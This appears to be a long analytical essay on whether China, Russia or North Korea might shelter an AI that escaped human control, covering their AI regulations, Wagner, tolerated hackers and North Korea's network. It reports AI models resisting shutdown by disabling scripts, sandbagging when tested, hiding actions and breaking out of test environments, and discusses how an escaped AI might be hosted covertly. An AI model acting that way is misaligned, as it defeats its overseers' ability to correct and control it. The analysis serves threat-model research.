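The tests shape what the chatbots say. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, an investigation that questioned three Chinese chatbots in simplified Chinese from accounts set to New York, found that all three followed the official line on China's political system and territorial claims, sometimes word for word. Unwanted content still gets through. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reported that authorities removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in one three-month period, and that some officials worried more regulation would leave China in the second tier. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard doubts that Beijing can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their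 models so quickly.

A pass mark of 90 per cent is reasonable for conversation, because if a chatbot says something forbidden about Tiananmen, one user reads it and the company can correct the model. An agent that followed its orders nine times out of ten but broke into a ministry's network the tenth time would be intolerable. The procedure also assumes that a model will answer the public as it answers its examiners, but an AI with its own aims might have a reason to behave better during the test.

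### Looser when behind, stricter when ahead

Beijing has alternately loosened and tightened its control over AI companies. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper finds that China's leaders favour growth and leave companies more freedom when they think the country is technologically weak, and reassert control when they feel strong. The paper divides the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | Beijing's view of Chinese AI | Economy | What the government did |
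|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind and catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Planned to lead the world by 2030, invested heavily, wrote few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead, above all in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Stopped Ant Group's share sale, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softened its chatbot rules, postponed a general AI law |
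| Since early 2025 | Near the frontier after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak, with investors holding back | Required labels on AI-generated content, limited the travel of leading researchers, pushed AI into industry |

The chatbot measures are the clearest case of loosening. The April 2023 draft required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars published objections, and Baidu, which had just released a chatbot to invited users, lobbied quietly. The July 2023 version requires providers only to take effective measures to increase those qualities. "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," the title of an article by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, summed up the mood.

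China tightened its control again after DeepSeek, a little-known start-up, released a model in January 2025 that rivalled the best American ones. Officials in DeepSeek's home province of Zhejiang reportedly began screening investors who wanted to meet its managers, and some employees reportedly had to give up their passports. The May 2025 version of its model was also the most strictly controlled the company had released, according to test data cited in the China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall*. But the regulator had also been approving chatbots faster, with 238 filed in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Carnegie takes this as a sign that the regulator had become more confident of controlling them.

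A pattern across only four periods is weak evidence. Until 2025 the economy and China's confidence in its technology rose and fell together, so we can't tell from the earlier periods which of them changed policy. The timing also doesn't fully fit the pattern, because the deepfake rules date from January 2023, after ChatGPT had shaken Beijing's confidence.

The cycle implies that Beijing would be most open to hosting an escaped AI when China felt furthest behind, as the advantage view would predict. But in 2023 Beijing gave up only a standard that nobody could meet. It kept its control over the companies through provider liability, the filing requirement and the power to suspend a service. Relaxing the rules for its own developers was also a safer way to catch up than hosting an escaped AI, and about two years after ChatGPT one of those developers had nearly closed the gap. A government with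 no such developers would have fewer alternatives to hosting one.

### Loss of control enters the official documents

In 2024, Chinese officials began to write about AI escaping human control. On September 9, TC260, the national committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The committee could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Apart from the self-awareness, this AI is close to the system in Shulman's scenario.

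In 2024 the idea was one item in a long list. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025), from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, places it in the same category as job losses, the electricity use of data centres and students who rely on AI too much. The framework's second version, of September 2025, gave the idea more weight. It added the possibility that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before seeking resources and power, and it made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

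In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern in the second version about loss of control and about the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. They also note that the Party was still as focused as ever on information content.

By September 2026 the committee was writing about incidents as well as scenarios. It released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports. A boxed passage in the framework describes models that were told to shut down but kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some exploited flaws in their test environment to break out and into real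 systems to raise a test score. The passage names no company, but the last case closely matches the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier.

The committee concludes that such behaviour makes a model harder to operate and interrupt, and its safety test results harder to trust. This matters because China's chatbot rules depend on testing before release. The framework also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may form its own intention to attack a network, and that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement.

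The frameworks show that China's regulators, at least, have recognised the danger. This weakens the objection to the reluctance view that rulers might not recognise the risk before they came to depend on the AI. It is harder to know how much the security services or the top leaders have absorbed. The frameworks are guidance from a standards committee and carry no penalties, and the 2026 version still lists promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

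### Guidelines for agents

On May 8, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) contains a full translation. The guidelines distinguish between decisions that only the user may make, decisions the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. Even when the agent decides alone, the user keeps the final say and the right to know what it is doing. The guidelines don't specify which decisions belong in each group, so a company can't tell from them whether its agent may pay a bill or delete a file without asking.

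They also propose registration platforms that would give each agent a digital identity and list what it can do, who developed it and how it runs. In sensitive industries, regulators would decide where agents may operate and could require filing, testing and product recalls. Agents for entertainment or ordinary office work would face mostly self-assessment and the rules of the platforms that distribute them.

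A system that copied itself from machine to machine would have no user with the final say and no developer to carry out a recall, and its copies would be unregistered unless it forged their identities. A Chinese agency would need an exception to almost every principle in the guidelines to run such a system openly.

The guidelines are less strict than some press accounts suggest. Reuters describes them as requiring developers to improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. In Geopolitechs' translation, the passage appears in a section on research and calls for tools that would provide that ability. The government is asking engineers to invent part of the control it wants. It is sincere enough about control to direct research toward it, but Chinese companies are deploying agents before anyone has shown that the controls work.

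China also wants agents to be widely used. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The target covers agents together with smart devices such as AI-equipped phones and cars, so a country could reach 70 per cent largely through phone sales. The 70 per cent figure comes from this document, though some accounts attribute it to the later agent guidelines. Those guidelines name 19 uses for agents, from scientific research to social governance, according to the state news agency Xinhua's report *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

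In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official acknowledged that agents' high autonomy and broad permissions bring risks such as privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. He presented the guidelines as a way to achieve both development and security.

Many Chinese experts think people can control AI agents. According to Geopolitechs, they believe Americans who fear that agents will acquire resources and slip out of control are assuming "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". They argue that people can cap an agent's computing power, spending and access, and can shut it down. Officials who share this confidence might host an escaped AI because they believe quotas and a shutdown switch would keep it under control.

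The attack on Hugging Face challenged that confidence, as did the Chinese model Kimi K3, which bypassed a British test environment in August 2026. On September 1 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems. The Standard (2026), which carried a fuller version of the Reuters report, adds that China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. A mandatory standard would have legal force that the chatbot standard lacks, and it would be the best evidence so far of how much control Beijing will insist on when that control burdens its companies.

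The industry's own promises are milder. On November 4, 2026, twenty organisations led by a research institute under the industry ministry signed a self-discipline convention on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were among them. Of the eight measures in the trade site's summary, four are about connecting agents to one another and spreading their use. The other four cover trust, security, oversight and user protection. Companies will answer to industry associations and the public. The summary does not mention shutting an agent down.

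### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own devices, became popular in China in early 2026. According to unconfirmed press reports, state bodies and banks told staff to keep it off work machines, while some local governments offered subsidies to businesses that built on it. Xinhua showed the program openly, illustrating its story on the May guidelines with a photograph of OpenClaw running on a phone, taken in Huzhou on March 11.

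If the reports are accurate, the two policies are consistent. An agent in a small company's office can do limited damage and may help the local economy, while the same agent on a bank's computers could move money or leak records. A government that wanted agents everywhere except near its own secrets would adopt both policies, and it would presumably be even more careful with an agent that had already escaped someone else's control.

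Even if there was a ban on work machines, the Chinese government was willing to use AI in its own offices. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the planning commission had already published the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which cover the use of large AI models in government offices. With an approved deployment, the office knows who installed the model and what it can access, but an employee who installs an agent on his own may give it his passwords without telling anyone.

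Using OpenClaw is still only loosely comparable to hosting an AI that a state could not control, because its user can delete it. Officials' caution about OpenClaw shows that they worry about unsupervised access to sensitive systems, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if an agent offered them access to an enemy's systems.

### What China's leaders have said

Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as calling on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, collected such statements to show that Beijing is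 willing to cooperate, so it had reason to choose encouraging ones. Xi's own words are still much better evidence of official concern than Musk's account of his conversations in 2023.

Chinese officials treat a leader's phrases as instructions. The framework of September 2026 lists keeping AI always under human control among its aims, in nearly the same words Xi had used two months earlier. Officials who draft rules, approve budgets or assess one another's loyalty will know the phrase, and any who proposed sheltering an AI that nobody could command would have to explain why they were contradicting it.

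The phrase is also vague, because Xi did not say which humans must be in control or how they would prove it. An AI that answered to him alone would satisfy his words, and so would one that his officials wrongly believed to be obedient.

Chen Yixin, the state security minister, raised a different concern on September 13, 2026, when he warned of the danger American models pose to China's critical infrastructure. This concern could make his ministry either less or more willing to host an autonomous AI. It strengthens the suspicion that such an AI is a trap, but a minister who believes the United States has gained a new class of cyber weapon also has a reason to want one.

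Chinese state media rejected American proposals to slow down. After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI called for moderation in September 2026, China Daily described their statements as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to editorials quoted by CNA. The Global Times added that excluding China from AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. Chinese officials can therefore use loss of control as a diplomatic argument, and some of their public statements about it are aimed at foreign audiences. This is a reason to give the statements less weight but not to ignore them, because the same concern appears in technical documents that Chinese developers are supposed to use.

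### Talks with Washington

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Carnegie, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss safety, the Chinese sent a delegation more concerned with foreign affairs, and the talks stalled. The two governments returned to the subject at Trump's summit with Xi in September 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Washington had announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange was due by November.

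An incident channel would make hosting somewhat riskier for China. If an American system escaped and traces of it led to Chinese machines, the United States could ask China about it directly, and a false answer could wreck the dialogue if discovered. China might still lie, as governments do about espionage. As far as is publicly known, the agreement gives neither side a way to inspect the other's data centres. The United States might also never learn of an AI that a Chinese company had built and lost control of, so the channel would do little to discourage China from keeping it running.

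### Rules for companies and the state's own systems

The guidelines and standards cover companies, platforms and users, but include almost nothing on what the army or the Ministry of State Security may do with systems they run themselves. China tightly controls its domestic internet while its intelligence services break into foreign networks, and officials see no contradiction because both activities protect or extend the Party's power. China could likewise impose strict rules on commercial agents while running a secret programme.

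Secrecy also changes the risks of sheltering an escaped AI. If China announced that it was doing so, it would publicly contradict Xi, damage its claim to a leading role in global AI governance, and give other governments grounds for sanctions or worse. A secret programme would avoid those consequences while it stayed hidden, but the AI itself would still be a danger to the regime. The Chinese documents describe that danger well, which is some evidence that China would be reluctant to shelter an AI even in secret. But people at the internet regulator and the standards committee wrote them, and a small group in the security services could reach a different conclusion without consulting those people.

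Xi's demand could make a secret programme harder to stop. Suppose a laboratory under the security ministry finds that a model it trained has begun to disable its own shutdown script. Its director can report this and admit that he has failed to keep AI under human control, or he can call it a technical fault, restrict the model's access and carry on. Calling it a fault is safer for his career, at least in the short run, and Lim's point about false reports from frightened officers applies to him too. The leadership would believe that its rule was being followed when the state was already hosting an AI it did not control.

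The mandatory agent standard could reduce this risk if it covered government systems and protected the people who report a failure. Under the guidelines of May 2026, the internet regulator and the ministries responsible for sensitive sectors decide which uses are permitted there, so a ministry with its own agents might decide what those agents are allowed to do.

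## What do Russia's AI rules and its use of irregular forces show?

Russia passed its first dedicated AI law three years after China's chatbot rules, and it has much less advanced AI to regulate. Its rules deal mainly with who owns a model and what values it expresses, and so far they barely cover what an agent may do. Russia's use of irregular forces is a closer parallel to hosting an AI it could not control. The Kremlin paid and armed Wagner, a private army that eventually marched on Moscow, and it has largely left criminal hackers alone as long as they target foreigners.

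### The law of July 2026

Russia published its AI law, 243-FZ, on July 26, 2026, after Putin signed it. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the law covers only models with at least 1 billion parameters. The law creates two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national".

The law firm Pepeliaev Group sets out the criteria for sovereign and national AI models in *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). The developer of either kind must be a Russian company under Russian control, and the model must run in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. The state must also confirm that the model complies with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The developer of a sovereign model must direct every stage of its development and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national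 model may contain foreign open-source components if the developer determines the model's essential characteristics. Developers who qualify can get state support, including government data for training.

The law does not ban foreign models. An earlier draft, published in March 2026, would have limited their use in medicine, public administration and critical infrastructure, according to www1.ru (2026). It also had a stricter category of "trusted" models, which federal security bodies would have checked. Large companies and business associations objected, and Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) reports that the government accepted only some of their objections. The government dropped the trusted category but kept the principle of respect for traditional values. The March bill was still in preparation in July, according to a briefing by the law firm Firm.One, *Закон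 о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), so the stricter ideas may return.

Much of what the press describes as Russian AI regulation had not taken effect by December 2026.

| Measure | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 117 of the information security regulator, FSTEC | Protection of state information systems, including AI in them | In force since March 1, 2026 |
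| Law 325-FZ | Which software state systems and critical infrastructure may use | In force since March 1, 2026 |
| Law 243-FZ, general part | Principles, including traditional values, and the powers of each state body | In force since September 1, 2026 |
| Law 243-FZ, remaining parts | Sovereign and national models, developers' duties, labels on AI content | Adopted, starts March 1, 2027 |
| Rules for testing a model's values | Only models whose developers want sovereign or national status | Draft, planned for March 1, 2027 |
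| Limits on what AI agents may do alone | Not yet specified | Proposed by Putin on November 26, 2026 |

The law lets the government decide where officials may use only sovereign or national models, for instance in state information systems. No model can hold either status before March 2027, so this power has not yet affected anyone. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reports that existing systems will be exempt until September 2032 if their data stay in Russia.

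Order 117 already applies to AI in state systems. Anton Basharin, a manager at a Russian software security company, summarises the two relevant requirements in *Методика тестирования безопасности систем ИИ*. Agencies must protect the data, models, parameters and processes involved, and have statistical criteria for unreliable answers and a way to respond to them. These requirements address theft, tampering and mistakes, but not an AI that acts against its operator.

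### A test of values

The digital ministry published its draft rules for the values test in late November 2026. According to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026), the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences would ask each model test questions and compare its answers with reference answers, partly using other AI models. The institute would update and publish the questions no more than once a year.

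Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* reports that testers could send the model any number of questions on any subject. The ministry expects compliance to cost all developers combined 498 million roubles (about $6 million) over six years. After the test, the ministry would send the application to the security agencies for approval, and a government commission would make the final decision, according to CNews' *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026).

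Like China's test, this one is based on a model's answers, and a developer could train it on the published questions. But China tests chatbots before they reach the public, while Russia would test only those whose developers want privileges. Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values"* (2026) argues that the concern with values comes from Russian military doctrine, which since at least 2014 has treated the formation of values and collective identity as a security battlefield. That would help explain why security agencies have a say in approving a chatbot.

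An escaped American model could not qualify for either status. It would have no Russian developer, and nobody in Russia could reproduce its training or determine its characteristics. Developers must write operating rules that cover a model's limits, updates and withdrawal from service, and nobody could enforce those rules on an uncontrolled AI. The law also defines large models as programs that pursue objectives set by a person. But failing to qualify would hardly matter to a security service that ran such an AI in secret, because it would not apply for state support.

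### Putin's remarks on agents

At a conference organised by the state-controlled bank Sberbank on November 26, 2026, Putin called for limits on what AI agents may do without a human. TASS's *AI boundaries without human oversight must be clearly defined* quotes him as saying that agents are becoming "increasingly intelligent and cunning" and are getting around some restrictions, or trying to. The speech is better evidence that Russia's leadership has noticed the problem of control than the values rules are. Putin also proposed mechanisms for agents to conclude and carry out transactions, so he wants to use them as well as restrain them.

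Putin also warned against dependence on foreign software. According to TASS's *President Putin's key statements at AI Journey conference*, he feared that someone abroad might press a "button" and stop everything in Russia from working, or that foreigners might covertly use the software for their own purposes. The first fear could make an escaped American AI more attractive, because its former developer could no longer switch it off. The second would make it less attractive, because Russia might suspect a trap.

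Russia has a stronger reason than China to want outside help. ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot* reports that Russian companies rely heavily on the Chinese open models Qwen and DeepSeek, and that even Yandex and Sberbank, which make the leading Russian assistants, used Western and Chinese models in training them. If a government loosens control when it feels behind, as Beijing did after ChatGPT, Moscow should be more open than Beijing to an unusual offer of help.

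But Western sanctions also leave Russia short of the chips it would need to offer an autonomous AI. The draft rules require each computing cluster behind a sovereign model to reach 4 exaflops, or 4 quintillion calculations a second. That is roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if the ministry counts in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. The largest American cluster had about 200,000 chips of that class in 2025. An escaped AI could find much more computing power elsewhere, though perhaps not with military protection.

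### What Russia pays for control of the internet

The values test would cause little disruption, and Russia's internet restrictions show that it will accept far more for the sake of control. In May 2025, regional authorities began switching off mobile internet, sometimes for days. Officials said that Ukrainian drones used the mobile network to navigate. The monitoring project Na Svyazi counted more than 2,000 shutdowns in July 2025.

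Card payments, taxi apps and navigation failed during the shutdowns, so in September 2025 the digital ministry published a list of sites that would stay available. It included government portals, the Mir payment system, large online shops, Yandex and the social network VK. A phone limited to this list can reach only what officials have approved, whereas China's filters mostly block forbidden addresses and let the rest through.

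The government also pushed people towards Max, a messenger made by the state-controlled company VK. In August 2025 the communications regulator restricted voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram. Since September 1, 2025, sellers have had to install Max on every new phone and tablet. In February 2026 the regulator slowed Telegram down and blocked WhatsApp, which had about 100 million users in Russia. Pro-war bloggers protested against the Telegram slowdown because Russian soldiers used the app at the front.

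Top10VPN, which reviews software for getting around such blocks, estimated that shutdowns cost Russia $11.9 billion in 2025, more than they cost any other country and about half a per cent of Russia's annual output. The estimate is rough because it uses a formula for the value of online activity rather than companies' accounts, and Top10VPN has a commercial interest in the subject. Even if the true figure is half that, Russia gave up billions of dollars, as well as some convenience for its own troops.

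This supports the reluctance view, since a government that accepts such heavy costs to control which websites a phone can reach would presumably hate to have an AI on its networks that it could not command. But the shutdowns were also a defence against Ukrainian drones. The Kremlin accepted those costs because it was at war, and it might accept an AI that promised to stop the drones for the same reason.

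### Wagner's usefulness

Wagner began as a small force that fought alongside pro-Russian separatists in eastern Ukraine in 2014. Dmitry Utkin, a former special forces officer, commanded it. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who had spent nine years in Soviet prisons and later catered for the Kremlin, financed and ran it.

Wagner let Russia fight abroad with little political damage. Its men took part in ground battles in Syria, and the army did not count their deaths in its official losses. They supported the commander Khalifa Haftar in Libya. In the Central African Republic they protected the president from 2018, and companies linked to Prigozhin obtained gold and diamond concessions. They began arriving in Mali in late 2021, as France was reducing its forces there.

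Russian law prohibits mercenary activity, and for years the Kremlin denied any connection with Wagner. Prigozhin sued journalists who linked him to the group, and admitted only in September 2022 that he had founded it. The Kremlin's denials mattered most in February 2018, when several hundred pro-government fighters, many of them from Wagner, attacked a position near Deir ez-Zor in Syria where American troops were stationed. Russian officers told the Americans that the attackers were not theirs, and American aircraft and artillery then killed many of them. Because Moscow had disowned the men, it could let the matter drop and avoid a confrontation with another nuclear power.

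By then Russia needed Wagner for a much larger war. After the invasion of Ukraine stalled, the state gave Wagner heavy weapons and let Prigozhin recruit in prisons. In January 2023 the United States estimated that Wagner had about 50,000 men in Ukraine, 40,000 of them convicts. Wagner led the assault on Bakhmut, which fell in May 2023 after about ten months of fighting. Prigozhin said that about 20,000 of his men had died there. Putin later disclosed that the state had spent about 86 billion roubles, then roughly $1 billion, on pay and bonuses for Wagner in the year to May 2023.

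### The mutiny

Prigozhin spent the first half of 2023 accusing the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, of withholding ammunition. On June 10 the ministry ordered all volunteer formations to sign contracts with it by July 1, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Putin supported the order, and Prigozhin refused to sign.

On June 23 Prigozhin claimed that the army had attacked his camps, and he sent his men into Russia. By the next morning they had occupied the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don almost without resistance. A column drove towards Moscow and, according to Prigozhin, came within 200 kilometres of it. His men shot down several helicopters and a command aircraft, killing at least ten airmen. Putin called the mutiny treason and promised punishment. That evening Alexander Lukashenko, the ruler of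 Belarus, announced a deal. Prigozhin turned his men back, and the authorities dropped the criminal case.

Wagner surrendered its heavy weapons to the army in July. On August 23, two months after the mutiny began, Prigozhin, Utkin and eight others died when their plane crashed north of Moscow. Western officials suspected an assassination, which the Kremlin denied. Two days after the crash, Putin ordered members of volunteer formations to swear allegiance to Russia. The defence ministry offered Wagner's men contracts and gradually took over its African operations through a new force, the Africa Corps. In June 2025 Wagner announced it was leaving Mali, but the Africa Corps stayed.

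Prigozhin resembled the eunuchs and foreign guards whom earlier rulers thought safe. He had a criminal record and no party behind him, and he relied on the state for ammunition and money. He still mutinied when the ministry tried to take back command, while he had an army to use. He said he wanted to remove the military leadership, not Putin. A host that tried to regain control of an AI might provoke it in the same way, and the attempt might be more dangerous than the years of cooperation before it.

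Russia kept most of what it wanted from Wagner once Prigozhin was gone. The fighters had skills and contacts that were still useful under another commander, and many were willing to sign a new contract. An uncontrolled AI's skills and aims come from the same weights, so its host could not separate them as easily and might have to give up the skills to get rid of the aims.

### Hackers who spare Russia

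Russian-speaking ransomware gangs break into companies' networks, lock their files and demand payment. Many of their programs check a computer's language settings and stop if they find Russian. The DarkSide gang's software, which led to the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline in May 2021, made this check. Russia rarely prosecutes gangs that attack only foreign victims, and its constitution forbids extraditing its citizens.

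Some hackers have worked directly for the state. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with using criminals to steal data from Yahoo. One of the criminals, Alexsey Belan, was already wanted in the United States. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2024 that Russian intelligence had tasked the gang Evil Corp with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO countries.

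The FSB showed in early 2022 that it could end this tolerance whenever it chose. On January 14 it announced raids on 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected members of REvil, a gang that had attacked hundreds of businesses through the American software company Kaseya. It seized more than 426 million roubles and 20 expensive cars. The FSB said it had acted at the request of the United States. President Joe Biden had pressed Putin about ransomware for months. Russian troops were then gathering around Ukraine, so many observers took the arrests as a bargaining move. Cooperation with the United States collapsed after Russia invaded in February. Russian courts later convicted eight of the men, mainly over stolen bank card data. Four received prison terms in October 2024, and the other four were released in June 2025 because they had already served their time in custody.

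Leaving hackers alone requires much less of a state than hosting an AI, since hackers bring their own computers and the police only have to do nothing. The bargain also binds only the criminals, so other people can still use their software against Russia. After the Conti gang declared its support for Russia in February 2022, someone leaked its code, and within weeks hackers were using a modified version against Russian organisations. Even if an AI promised to spare its host, the host would have to worry that somebody might alter a copy.

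### Punishment before and after the fact

Putin had reason to believe he could punish these people. Prigozhin had a family and property and could be physically harmed, and the hackers lived in Russian cities where the FSB could find them. Communist security services reasoned similarly about the foreign militants they sheltered during the Cold War. So a government that insists on control may still accept a dangerous agent while it is useful, if it expects to be able to punish that agent later.

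An uncontrolled AI could be just as useful, but for the reasons Veitch gives, a state might not be able to punish it unless the state had the only copy. The Russian cases therefore support the advantage view only where a ruler thinks, rightly or wrongly, that he could still destroy the AI.

The threat of punishment did not stop Prigozhin either. Any revenge Putin took came only after the mutiny had shown how few units would defend the road to Moscow. Putin survived because Prigozhin was open to a deal and turned back. A cautious ruler would therefore avoid any armed agent with its own chain of command, and since 2023 the Kremlin has required volunteer units to serve under Defence Ministry contracts. A more confident ruler might accept the risk, because the mutiny lasted about a day, its leader was dead within two months, and Russia kept Bakhmut, which Wagner had captured.

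## Does North Korea's isolation rule it out as a host?

North Korea controls the internet more tightly than China or Russia, and most of its people cannot reach the global network. It is also one of the countries that Shulman thought an escaped AI might approach. Its isolation could make an advanced AI very hard to run there, or easy to confine. But the regime also sends hackers and programmers onto the open internet to earn money, so we can't judge its leaders only by the rules they impose on ordinary citizens.

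### A network with no way out

North Koreans with permission to go online use a domestic intranet called Kwangmyong. *Digital Architecture of Control* (Baek, 2025) reports that 0% of the population has free access to the global internet. Chinese users can reach the global internet by getting around the filters, but Kwangmyong isn't connected to it.

The only North Koreans with internet access are government officials, specialised researchers and workers abroad, according to PSCORE's *Internet Freedom in the DPRK*. There is no reliable public count of them, and some have only indirect access. In 2017 the South China Morning Post described a chemistry postgraduate working at a Pyongyang library with more than 3,000 terminals. If he needed something from the internet, accredited university officials would look it up for him.

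The state also controls what people can do on their own devices. Security researchers who analyzed a North Korean tablet in 2016 found that it opened only files signed by the government or created on the tablet itself. It also took screenshots, which the user could see but not delete. A phone smuggled out of the country and examined by the BBC in 2025 took one every five minutes. 38 North's *Digital Surveillance in North Korea* (2024) reports that the state uses facial recognition and is building a database of citizens' photographs and fingerprints, though it may not yet be able to use everything it collects. These controls work against people who can't alter their own software, but an AI good at finding software flaws might be able to remove the controls.

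### Four blocks of addresses

North Korea's public part of the internet is tiny. According to APNIC's *The Internet in North Korea* (2015), a single provider, Star Joint Venture, held all of the country's 1,024 internet addresses in 2015, for a population of 24.9 million, and connected to the world through one company, China Unicom. A second route, through the Russian company TransTelecom, opened on October 1, 2017, according to CircleID's *Russia Providing an Internet Connection to North Korea* (2017). The cyber threat analysis company Recorded Future found that more of the addresses moved to the Russian route in September 2019, and that traffic rose by nearly 300 per cent over the nearly three years to early 2020. Some satellite links also exist, but Trend Micro could not establish in 2017 who was allowed to use them (*A Closer Look at North Korea’s Internet*).

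On March 18, 2025, a clerical error cut off much of this network. The registry for Asian internet addresses published a security record that authorised North Korea's addresses to be announced only as a single block of 1,024. Star was announcing them as four blocks of 256, so many foreign carriers rejected the announcements as invalid within minutes, according to the Internet Society's *North Korea Downed by Faulty ROA* (2025).

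But a country with few internet addresses can still have high capacity. Many computers can share one address, and a single fibre-optic cable can carry far more data than North Korea seems to use. An AI agent also mostly exchanges text and code, which need little bandwidth. A model with one terabyte of weights would take about 22 hours to transfer over a modest connection of 100 megabits a second, or a courier could bring it on a disk. So an AI in Pyongyang could direct operations abroad over a slow connection, though it would have trouble transferring large amounts of stolen data back to North Korea or training jointly with machines elsewhere.

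Heavy use of North Korea's network would also be hard to hide. Outsiders can check all 1,024 of the country's addresses, and *Your Friendly North Korean Network Observer* describes one such check. An AI would be less conspicuous in a country with millions of busy servers.

### The people whom the regime sends online

North Korea's hackers and IT workers live under different rules. The best public description of them is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), which covers January 2024 to September 2025. The team is run by eleven countries that enforce sanctions on North Korea, so it isn't neutral, but it draws on intelligence and company data that few others have.

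Most of North Korea's skilled hackers belong to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, its main foreign intelligence agency. The bureau's units include TraderTraitor, which steals cryptocurrency, and Kimsuky, which spies on officials, journalists and researchers. North Korean IT workers use false identities to get remote work at foreign companies and send most of their pay to the state. IT workers have also stolen cryptocurrency, and some help the hackers.

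Many of North Korea's IT workers are based abroad. The monitoring team found them in at least eight countries, with 1,000 to 1,500 in China, by far the largest group. North Korea was also planning to send 40,000 labourers to Russia, including several IT teams. This violates a UN resolution that gave governments until December 2019 to send home North Koreans earning income abroad. A security researcher explains in The Hacker News' *OFAC Sanctions DPRK IT Worker Network Funding WMD Programs* (2026) that one reason the workers operate from China is its more reliable internet. They can also use software to disguise their location. Others work from sites in Pyongyang, Sinuiju and Rason, which 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) describes as possible training and operations centres.

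The regime watches these people closely. In October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned Kim Ki Hyok, who heads an IT team in Russia, monitors its members and makes sure they meet their financial targets, according to CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme*. The hacking units also recruit talented graduates of Moranbong University, often from families with elite connections. These recruits have more to lose than most North Koreans, and the regime can reach their relatives at home.

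Supervision doesn't prevent every blunder. In March 2024, people who were probably North Korean IT workers stole cryptocurrency worth $62.5 million from the online game Munchables, where one of them worked as a developer. They managed to cash out only $6,220 and returned the rest the next day. They may have acted on orders, but their clumsy attempt to get away with the money looks improvised. According to 38 North, it is unclear to what extent such workers combine their ordinary jobs with opportunistic crime.

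### What the exception earns

The money helps explain why the regime risks letting these people online. The monitoring team attributes the theft of at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 to North Korea. The US State Department put the 2025 total above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The largest theft in 2025 took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit.

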